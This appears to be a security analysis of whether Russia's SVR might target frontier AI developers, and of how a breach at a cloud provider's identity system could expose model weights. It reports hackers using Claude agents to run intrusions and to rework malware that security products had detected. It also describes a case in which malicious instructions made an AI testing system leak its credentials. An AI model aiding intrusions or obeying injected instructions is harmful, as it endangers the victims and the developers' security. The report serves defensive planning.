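As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of the SVR breaking into a frontier AI developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable AI models. The closest case is Microsoft, which builds AI models and backs OpenAI, but it never said which of its internal systems Midnight Blizzard reached in 2024. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because some of the group's victims took about two years to notice the intrusion.

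The SVR has good reasons to target frontier AI developers, but its record suggests it would want their email and government correspondence more than their AI models.

AI companies already expect spies, though none of the evidence here points to Russia in particular. After a breach at OpenAI, employee Leopold Aschenbrenner warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI later fired him and said that the memo was not the reason. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied to work there.

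### The SVR's interest in technology

The SVR's job includes collecting scientific and economic intelligence as well as political secrets. Russian law directs the country's intelligence agencies to promote "scientific and technical progress" (quoted in Pellegrino, *The threat of state-sponsored industrial espionage*). In June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Putin visited the SVR's headquarters and called support for industrial and technological development one of its priorities. He said sanctions made this work more pressing.

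The Record's *Fears grow of Russian spies turning to industrial espionage* reported several experts' views on the speech. Keir Giles doubted that Russian intelligence had ever made technology theft less of a priority. Gavin Wilde, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council, thought Russia's former consulates in San Francisco and Seattle had probably been prime places for gathering information on technology companies. He believed their closure and the expulsions of Russian officers had given the SVR more reason to rely on hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

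The hackers' record moderately supports this argument. They targeted COVID-19 vaccine research in 2020 and have broken into dozens of technology companies. At many of those companies, however, they were looking for a way into customers' systems or for information about investigations into themselves. The vaccine campaign is the better precedent for an attack on an AI developer because the research itself was the target.

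European intelligence officials say that Russian technology theft has become more aggressive. Burrows (2026) interviewed senior officials from Sweden, Finland and Estonia in May 2026 for *Russian spies are more aggressively trying to steal Western technology*. Christoffer Wedelin of the Swedish Security Service said that all of Russia's security and intelligence services were helping to acquire Western technology, including machine tools, factory equipment, advanced research, and technology with both civilian and military uses. Juha Martelius, who runs Finland's security service, added space, quantum, Arctic and marine technology, and computer technology that sanctions bar Russia from buying.

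Neither man named AI, but this is weak evidence that Russian spies aren't interested in it, because both men were mainly describing what those spies look for in northern Europe, and most frontier AI developers are American. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned about the copying of American frontier models, but they accused Chinese companies, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026).

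An American criminal case suggests that Russia might also take an interest in an AI company because Ukraine uses its software in the war. In November 2026 prosecutors charged a Russian man with spying on employees of a defence technology company for the Russian government. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies the company as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in the war. The man allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near its Palo Alto office and carried Wi-Fi equipment that his handlers could control remotely to collect data from employees nearby. The court documents don't record whether the handlers obtained any data.

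An American official said Russia had targeted Palantir because it helped Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'* (2026). The charges are unproven, and the public accounts don't say which Russian service was involved. But if the allegation is right, an AI developer that supplies Ukraine or its allies' armed forces should expect more Russian attention than one that doesn't.

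### GTG-20006 and the stolen drone software

Hackers linked to the SVR's group have already used a frontier developer's product. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an intruder the company calls GTG-20006, which used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at every stage of its operations between December 2025 and August 2026. One of the operators was a Russian speaker who went by "JackPoterz".

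Anthropic did not attribute the activity to the SVR outright, but called its attribution "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard". The operations included the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Microsoft attributes to Storm-2945. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping to investigate those attacks, so Anthropic's and Microsoft's findings support each other less than findings from two separate investigations would.

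Claude helped the hackers draw up lists of people to target, build phishing sites, run commands inside victims' networks, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the hackers' malware, and reworked any that had been detected. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust the agents' instructions. Microsoft likewise found that Storm-2945 used AI in a significant portion of its operations.

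GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies, much the same kinds of victims Midnight Blizzard has always chosen. Anthropic's list of target types does not include AI developers.

The thefts from drone companies were less typical. The hackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, the code and tools other programmers use to build on it. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that they then spent several days working out the system's design with Claude's help. They recovered its parts list, the suppliers it depended on, and details of a product the company had not announced. Anthropic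 thought they were particularly interested in software for controlling military drones and for AI vision.

This is the closest known case to a theft of AI technology by the SVR's hackers, but the war is enough to explain it. Russia could use the information to copy the drone, defeat it, or interfere with its suppliers. Interest in the software that guides an enemy's drones doesn't imply interest in a general-purpose chatbot.

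The case weakens one of the older reasons for doubt. In 2022 Wilde said that Russia had become much worse than the KGB at turning stolen intelligence into something valuable. With Claude, the hackers needed only days to understand a complicated product. Russia would still have to manufacture anything it wanted to copy, which Claude can't do.

### Why might the SVR leave AI developers alone?

The best argument against expecting an attack is Microsoft's judgement that Midnight Blizzard's objectives rarely change and serve Russian foreign policy. Putin's 2022 speech, in which he told the SVR to help Russian industry, allows a rough test of this judgement. According to The Record, the group was still choosing victims who could offer political and foreign policy information soon afterwards.

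But a service can keep the same objectives and still choose new targets, as the group did with vaccine laboratories. AI developers now sell to governments, argue with them about military use of AI, and advise them on security, so spying on these developers could easily count as foreign policy work.

Russia's shortage of computing power is another reason for doubt. In 2022 its industry ministry acknowledged that the country's microelectronics industry was more than a decade behind its competitors and lacked production capacity. Sanctions also restrict imports of the advanced chips used for AI. A Russian company with complete instructions for training a frontier model might therefore be unable to use them.

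This argument is weaker for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and a spy agency would need to serve only its own analysts. A country that can't train such a model also gains the most from stealing one.

The SVR also has easier ways to get AI. It can download open-weight models, whose weights are public, or pay for access to a better model under a false name. Some Chinese companies have used a third method called distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic found operators linked to Alibaba sending Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Distillation needs no break-in, but the training takes computing power, so it suits Chinese companies better than Russian ones.

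When spies pay for access to a model, the developer can watch what they do. Anthropic disrupted GTG-20006's operations, published an account of them, and shared what it had learned with the authorities. It found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and Mythos has extra safeguards against such use. If the SVR came to depend on AI, it might well want a copy that nobody else could monitor or switch off. Open-weight models already offer that, so stealing weights is worth the trouble only if the stolen model is much better than the free ones.

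### What would the hackers want?

An AI developer holds several things that a foreign intelligence service might value, and the SVR's hackers have gone after some of them elsewhere.

| Prize | Possible use to the SVR | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A private copy of the model that no company can monitor | None known |
| Training methods | Helping Russian developers, if they have enough chips | Vaccine research; the drone software |
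| Users' conversations | Reading what officials and researchers ask and draft | Diplomats' and Russia experts' mailboxes |
| Staff email | Learning what the company knows about the hackers; finding passwords and keys | Microsoft's executives and security staff |
| Dealings with governments | Learning about policy, contracts and military uses | American agencies' correspondence with Microsoft |

Staff email and dealings with governments are the targets that best fit the group's past behaviour. At Microsoft it looked first for information about itself. Anthropic and OpenAI now hold such information too, because both helped investigate Storm-2945. The hackers have an obvious reason to read the email of the Anthropic staff tracking GTG-20006, if only to learn which of their accounts and servers the company hasn't found.

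The developers also have contacts of the kind the SVR has long wanted to know about. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, according to Constantin. Email between such people and the developers' leaders could contain the government's private views on AI or its plans for using it.

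Users' conversations are another possible target, because people put sensitive material into chatbots. In its September report, Anthropic described how two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude. One request, from a user who probably had ties to the Chinese military, included surveillance footage of a person being tracked. A Western diplomat might ask a chatbot to improve a confidential draft. A spy would have difficulty finding the few useful conversations among a vast number, but access to a named official's account would solve that problem. The group has plenty of practice at taking over individual accounts.

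Training methods are a less natural target, but the vaccine campaign shows that the SVR sometimes targets research. Methods are easier to steal than weights in one respect, because staff discuss them in documents and messages, the kind of material the group already collects. An intruder reading a developer's email for political reasons would probably come across some of these discussions.

Of the things the group might steal from an AI developer, model weights least fit its past behavior. There is no public case of it stealing a large AI model. Even in Microsoft's source code, it seemed to be looking for passwords and keys. This could change if frontier models became so useful for espionage or war that Russia's leaders decided they had to have one. The order to steal a model would then come from outside the group, so its past choices would be a poor guide.

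### How capable an attacker is the SVR?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a scale for this purpose in its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*. The scale has five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), each defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Type of operation | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
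| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, with up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading hacking institutions | 100 specialists for a year, with up to $10 million and a state's resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, with up to $1 billion and a state's resources |

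The SVR's normal work against a target it cares about belongs at OC4 on RAND's scale. The agency has a large staff and years of experience, writes its own malware, and can run several campaigns at once. Its hackers have little reason to fear arrest while they stay in Russia. The SolarWinds operation, with more than a year of preparation inside one company, was probably near the top of OC4. RAND reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states consider most important. The SVR might reach OC5 with the Kremlin's full support, but nothing in its public record shows that it has given AI that priority.

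The scale rates operations, so one agency's operations can fall at different levels. An ordinary criminal could have done the password guessing that got Midnight Blizzard into Microsoft, although few would have known how to use the test application the group found there. A developer that can stop attackers only up to OC3 might therefore still keep out the SVR's routine operations.

AI also makes RAND's scale harder to apply, because RAND counted the people an operation needs. Anthropic found that a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state's spies had each used AI to sustain campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled operators. If AI agents can replace much of that labour, an operation that RAND would have rated OC4 in 2024 may now need far fewer than 100 specialists, and the SVR could run more such operations.

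Anthropic's published security standard covers only some of the SVR's methods. A version of the company's policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, promises strong protection of model weights against criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". That would cover password spraying against hundreds of companies at once, but not an operation designed for Anthropic alone, as the SolarWinds one was designed for SolarWinds. The policy also excludes insiders who are sophisticated or work for a foreign state.

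## What does an AI developer risk when its cloud provider is breached?

An AI developer that rents its computers relies on the cloud provider to check who may use them. Someone who defeated those checks might read the developer's email, copy its source code and, in the worst case, steal its model weights. There seems to be no public report of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights this way. But Microsoft's identity systems have had two serious failures since 2023, and customers could not have prevented either.

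### Which developers depend on which clouds?

Google trains its models in its own cloud, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from other companies.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes research systems built on Microsoft's Azure, with Entra ID controlling who could sign in to them. The company has since added other suppliers. Oracle has the funding to deliver its infrastructure contract with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, will provide enough equipment to draw 457 megawatts, as Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. OpenAI's users depend on yet another supplier, Ory, whose *Fortifying the Front Line* names OpenAI as a customer for its sign-in software.

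Anthropic uses the three largest clouds and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner. It trains Claude on AI chips designed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Converge Digest lists Google as the second main supplier for training, and Microsoft as a supplier of Nvidia chips for training and answering users' requests. The published accounts of these deals don't identify the system Anthropic's staff use to sign in.

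Anthropic would find it expensive to leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft after a breach. Its filing for a stock market listing shows that it guaranteed them minimum payments of $121.3 billion, $110 billion and $44.9 billion respectively, even for capacity it doesn't use (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Some of its other contracts are easier to end. Either side can cancel its deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, from next year with 90 days' notice, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"*).

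A developer may also sell its models through a cloud without keeping the weights there. OpenAI began selling through Amazon's, Google's and Oracle's online marketplaces this year, according to *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'* (Haranas, 2026). But a marketplace listing doesn't show where the model runs.

### What does cloud identity control?

OpenAI's 2024 description shows how much of a developer's work can depend on one identity provider:

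- OpenAI kept its research weights in Azure storage accounts. Employees needed approval from more than one person to open them, and the permission expired after a set time.
- A key management service held encryption keys and passwords, and released them only to authorised people and programs.
- Kubernetes, a system that assigns work to large groups of computers, limited what each training job could do according to its role.
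- Automated build systems tested and installed changes to the infrastructure. More than one person had to approve a change to the code.

Each of these systems has to check who is requesting access, and those checks relied on Entra ID. An intruder with the right identity wouldn't normally have to break any encryption, because a storage service decrypts files for any request that passes its access checks.

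How far an intruder could get depends on what they take over.

| What the intruder controls | What they might reach | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One employee's email | That person's messages, and any passwords or keys in them | Keeping secrets out of email |
| An application | Whatever it has permission to use; for a training program, this may include weights | Narrow permissions and limits on outgoing data |
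| The tenant's most powerful administrator account | Email, other accounts and, after granting themselves more rights, computers and storage | Separate tenants, and alerts when anyone gains new rights |
| An account belonging to one of the provider's employees | Whatever the provider lets that employee do | Approval rules inside the provider |
| The provider's signing key, or a flaw in how it checks tokens | Potentially many customers at once | Very little that the customer controls |

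Corporate email and stored weights may be in separate systems but share an administrator. In Microsoft's cloud, global administrators can give themselves rights over whatever their organisation keeps in Azure, as the security researcher Mollema explains in *One Token to rule them all*. If a developer's email and weights were in the same tenant, an intruder with that role might need only a few more steps to get from the email to the weights.

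A developer can separate staff email from its research systems by using different tenants, or different companies' clouds, with different administrators. OpenAI said it had created dedicated research environments, but didn't say in that description where its staff email was hosted. Separation fails if someone emails a password or key for the research systems. Midnight Blizzard used credentials found in Microsoft's mailboxes to get into the company's source code in 2024.

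OpenAI's approval rule is a good precaution against a single dishonest or careless employee, but it may be less useful against someone who controls the whole tenant. OpenAI wrote its own program to handle approvals, but Azure still controlled access to the storage account. An administrator who could grant access directly in Azure might be able to bypass the program. OpenAI may well have had an undisclosed safeguard against this, since it deliberately withheld details of how it detects intruders.

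An intruder can also move quickly from a minor credential to a powerful one. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic described criminals who went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. Anthropic did not name the victim or say that it was an AI company.

### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included America's commerce secretary and its ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

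The hackers didn't have to steal anything from the victims first. They had one of Microsoft's own signing keys, which they used to forge sign-in tokens. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a panel of American officials and industry experts. It describes several mistakes that made the stolen key far more useful than it should have been:

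1. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but didn't.
2. It replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped doing so altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old.
3. The key was for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, it also worked for the email of companies and governments.

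Together, these let the group into essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. A customer's passwords, MFA and staff training made no difference. Microsoft was confident that the hackers had only read email, but the board noted that they could also have used the key to get into some other applications, including ones that Microsoft didn't make.

Microsoft still doesn't seem to know how the group got the key. Its investigators drew up 46 theories, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory that Windows saves when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. The board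 was right to object to the delay, because customers who believed the first explanation would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

Microsoft has a plausible lead. In 2021 it gave network access to an engineer from a company it had bought, without noticing that Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's laptop. The group then got into Microsoft's corporate network and looked for information about its identity systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected, but it has no direct evidence and lacked the logs to settle the question.

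The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It cited Midnight Blizzard's 2024 breach as a further sign that the company had not fixed its weaknesses.

Other providers had safeguards that might have limited the damage. Google had redesigned its system to record as many of the tokens it issued as possible in a database, where a forged one would have no matching entry. Amazon and Oracle gave customers separate keys, so a single stolen key would have opened much less. The board cited its meetings with these companies as its source and does not report testing their systems, so the comparison is better evidence that safer designs were possible than that the three companies are safe.

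### The flaw that could have opened almost any tenant

In July 2025, Mollema found an Entra ID flaw that he called probably the most impactful he would ever find. Microsoft's services used a special kind of token to act for users when communicating with each other, and an old programming interface failed to check which tenant the token came from. Mollema could therefore use a token from his test tenant to act as any user in another organisation's tenant, including its global administrator.

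MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives its severity as 10 out of 10. The flaw affected every tenant except, probably, those in the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, which Mollema could not test.

No customer could have blocked the attack, because these tokens bypassed organisations' sign-in rules. An intruder could have read a tenant's list of users, its security settings and its applications' permissions without leaving any record in the tenant. Changes would usually have appeared in the audit log, but they would have looked like a real administrator's.

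An AI developer that relied on Entra ID would have been as exposed as any other customer. An intruder acting as the developer's global administrator could have granted themselves access to its Azure storage. They might then have run into restrictions on network access or outgoing data, and would probably have left traces while trying to remove those restrictions. These barriers could have determined whether the intruder only learned about the developer's systems or also got the model weights.

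Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its own records, but customers had no records that would show whether someone had read their data. Practical 365 noted that Microsoft had missed the flaw throughout its Secure Future Initiative, which began in November 2023.

The quick repair also shows one advantage of relying on a large provider. SecurityWeek quoted Microsoft as saying that customers did not need to do anything, and every tenant got the fix at about the same time, while many TeamCity servers stayed unpatched for months. A developer that ran its own sign-in server would avoid a flaw like Mollema's but would have to protect its own signing key from the SVR. That would probably be a bad trade for most companies. But a failure in a provider's central system can affect thousands of customers at once.

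### Tokens stolen from a smaller supplier

Failures at suppliers other than hyperscalers can also expose their customers' clouds. Many companies use software as a service (SaaS), programs that another company runs for them over the internet, and let those programs hold tokens for their accounts.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described an intrusion at a SaaS company by criminals it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. The intruders first extracted data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. They then copied the company's store of active sessions, which contained more than 2,100 sets of Entra ID tokens from the tenants of more than 40 companies. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

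Anthropic did not report how many of the tokens still worked or what the criminals did with them, so the theft does not amount to 40 confirmed cloud break-ins. But responders at those companies would have had very little time to revoke the tokens, even if the supplier had noticed the theft immediately.

Criminals have also deliberately targeted AI developers' suppliers. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking, financially motivated hacker it calls GTG-50020, who used malicious instructions to make an AI company's automated testing system reveal its credentials, including working keys to several AI providers' services. The hacker then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased version of Claude, but more than a dozen different approaches failed.

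The stolen keys belonged to Anthropic's customers, and the hacker never got into Anthropic's own systems. Such a key lets someone send questions to a model and receive answers, but not copy the weights. The case still points to a risk with outside companies that test unreleased models, because they may have access that the public doesn't.

### What can a developer still control?

Cloud providers normally encrypt stored data and manage the keys themselves. A developer can instead keep the master key in its own hardware, so that the provider has to request it before decrypting the model weights. Someone who copied the provider's disks would then be unable to read the weights, and the developer could cut off access in an emergency.

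A developer that holds its own encryption key must still make it available whenever it trains or runs the model. If an intruder signs in as a program with permission to read the weights, the system will decrypt them as usual. Customer-held keys therefore help more against theft from the provider's storage than against a forged identity. Withdrawing the key would also stop the developer's own work.

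Confidential computing protects data while it is in use, and can also let the developer check what software is running before releasing a key. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for new protections of this kind on AI chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* lists trusted computing for AI chips first among OpenAI's six proposals, which also include stronger separation between tenants.

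This could protect weights from many of the provider's employees, and even from an intruder who controlled the rest of the machine. Its main weakness is that somebody has to decide which software to trust, and an intruder who got their own program approved might receive the decrypted weights inside the protected area. The developer also has to trust the chip's maker. Anthropic would have the added difficulty of needing comparable protection on three families of chips. There seems to be no public figure for how much of either company's computing works this way.

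OpenAI allowed its research systems to connect only to internet addresses on an approved list. A spy has to copy weights out of a developer's systems to use them, and this limit makes that harder even if the spy has a valid token. Weights are also large, so the developer has a chance to notice an unusual transfer.

Size alone is not much protection, however, since the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. The computers running a public model can't be completely cut off, because they have to send out its answers. An administrator can also change the approved list, which is a good reason to have different people manage the list and the weights.

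Anthropic says that using several kinds of hardware makes Claude more resilient for customers. This is true of outages, because if one provider has to shut down its systems after a breach, the developer can keep working on another provider's.

A second cloud provider helps much less against theft, because a thief needs only one copy. If the same model weights are in three clouds, the developer has to secure all three, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure cloud. A second cloud improves secrecy mainly when the developer uses it to separate data, for instance by keeping email with one provider and unreleased weights with another.

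Of the four, limits on outgoing data seem the most useful against a stolen or forged identity, as long as the intruder can't use that identity to change them. Encrypted computing could eventually do more because it reduces how much the developer has to trust the provider. Hardware security keys, which OpenAI's staff use according to SecurityBrief, protect against phishing but would not have stopped Storm-0558 or prevented anyone from exploiting the flaw Mollema found.

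The cloud provider also has to supply some of the protection. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that customers get free records of all access to their business data, including access by the provider. Without those records, a developer may never learn that a provider employee, or someone using an employee's account, has opened its files.

### What do the security standards promise?

RAND's 2024 study matched each of its five levels of attacker with a level of security. A developer at security level 4 should be able to stop most operations at attacker level OC4, the level at which the SVR normally works against an important target. RAND thought protection against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years.

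These levels apply to the whole system around the weights. A developer whose own offices and software met level 4 would not be at level 4 if an OC3 criminal group could get the weights through the developer's cloud provider.

Anthropic's policy has a lower target, since it doesn't cover state operations designed for Anthropic alone. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, which quotes the policy, mainly argues that Anthropic probably couldn't keep its promise to stop corporate spies. According to the essay, the promise must cover spies at the cloud providers that host Anthropic's models, and those providers control the machines.

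The argument depends on how one reads the policy, and it would be strange for Amazon or Google to risk its cloud business by stealing from a customer it has invested in. But the same weakness matters even if the provider is honest. If its senior engineers can technically reach a customer's weights, a spy who takes over one of their accounts may be able to as well. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account in 2021.

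OpenAI's published standards don't specify a level of attacker that can be compared with RAND's. Its 2024 description names "unauthorized exfiltration and compromise" as the threat and says the company relies on Azure to authorise access to the weights. A later OpenAI document on deploying its models in other countries promises hardware-backed security and further investment against insiders, supply-chain attacks and advanced hacking. These promises cover the right subjects but are too general for an outsider to test. Neither document explains whether the weights would stay safe if an intruder controlled the cloud provider's identity system, as Storm-0558 partly did for at least six weeks.
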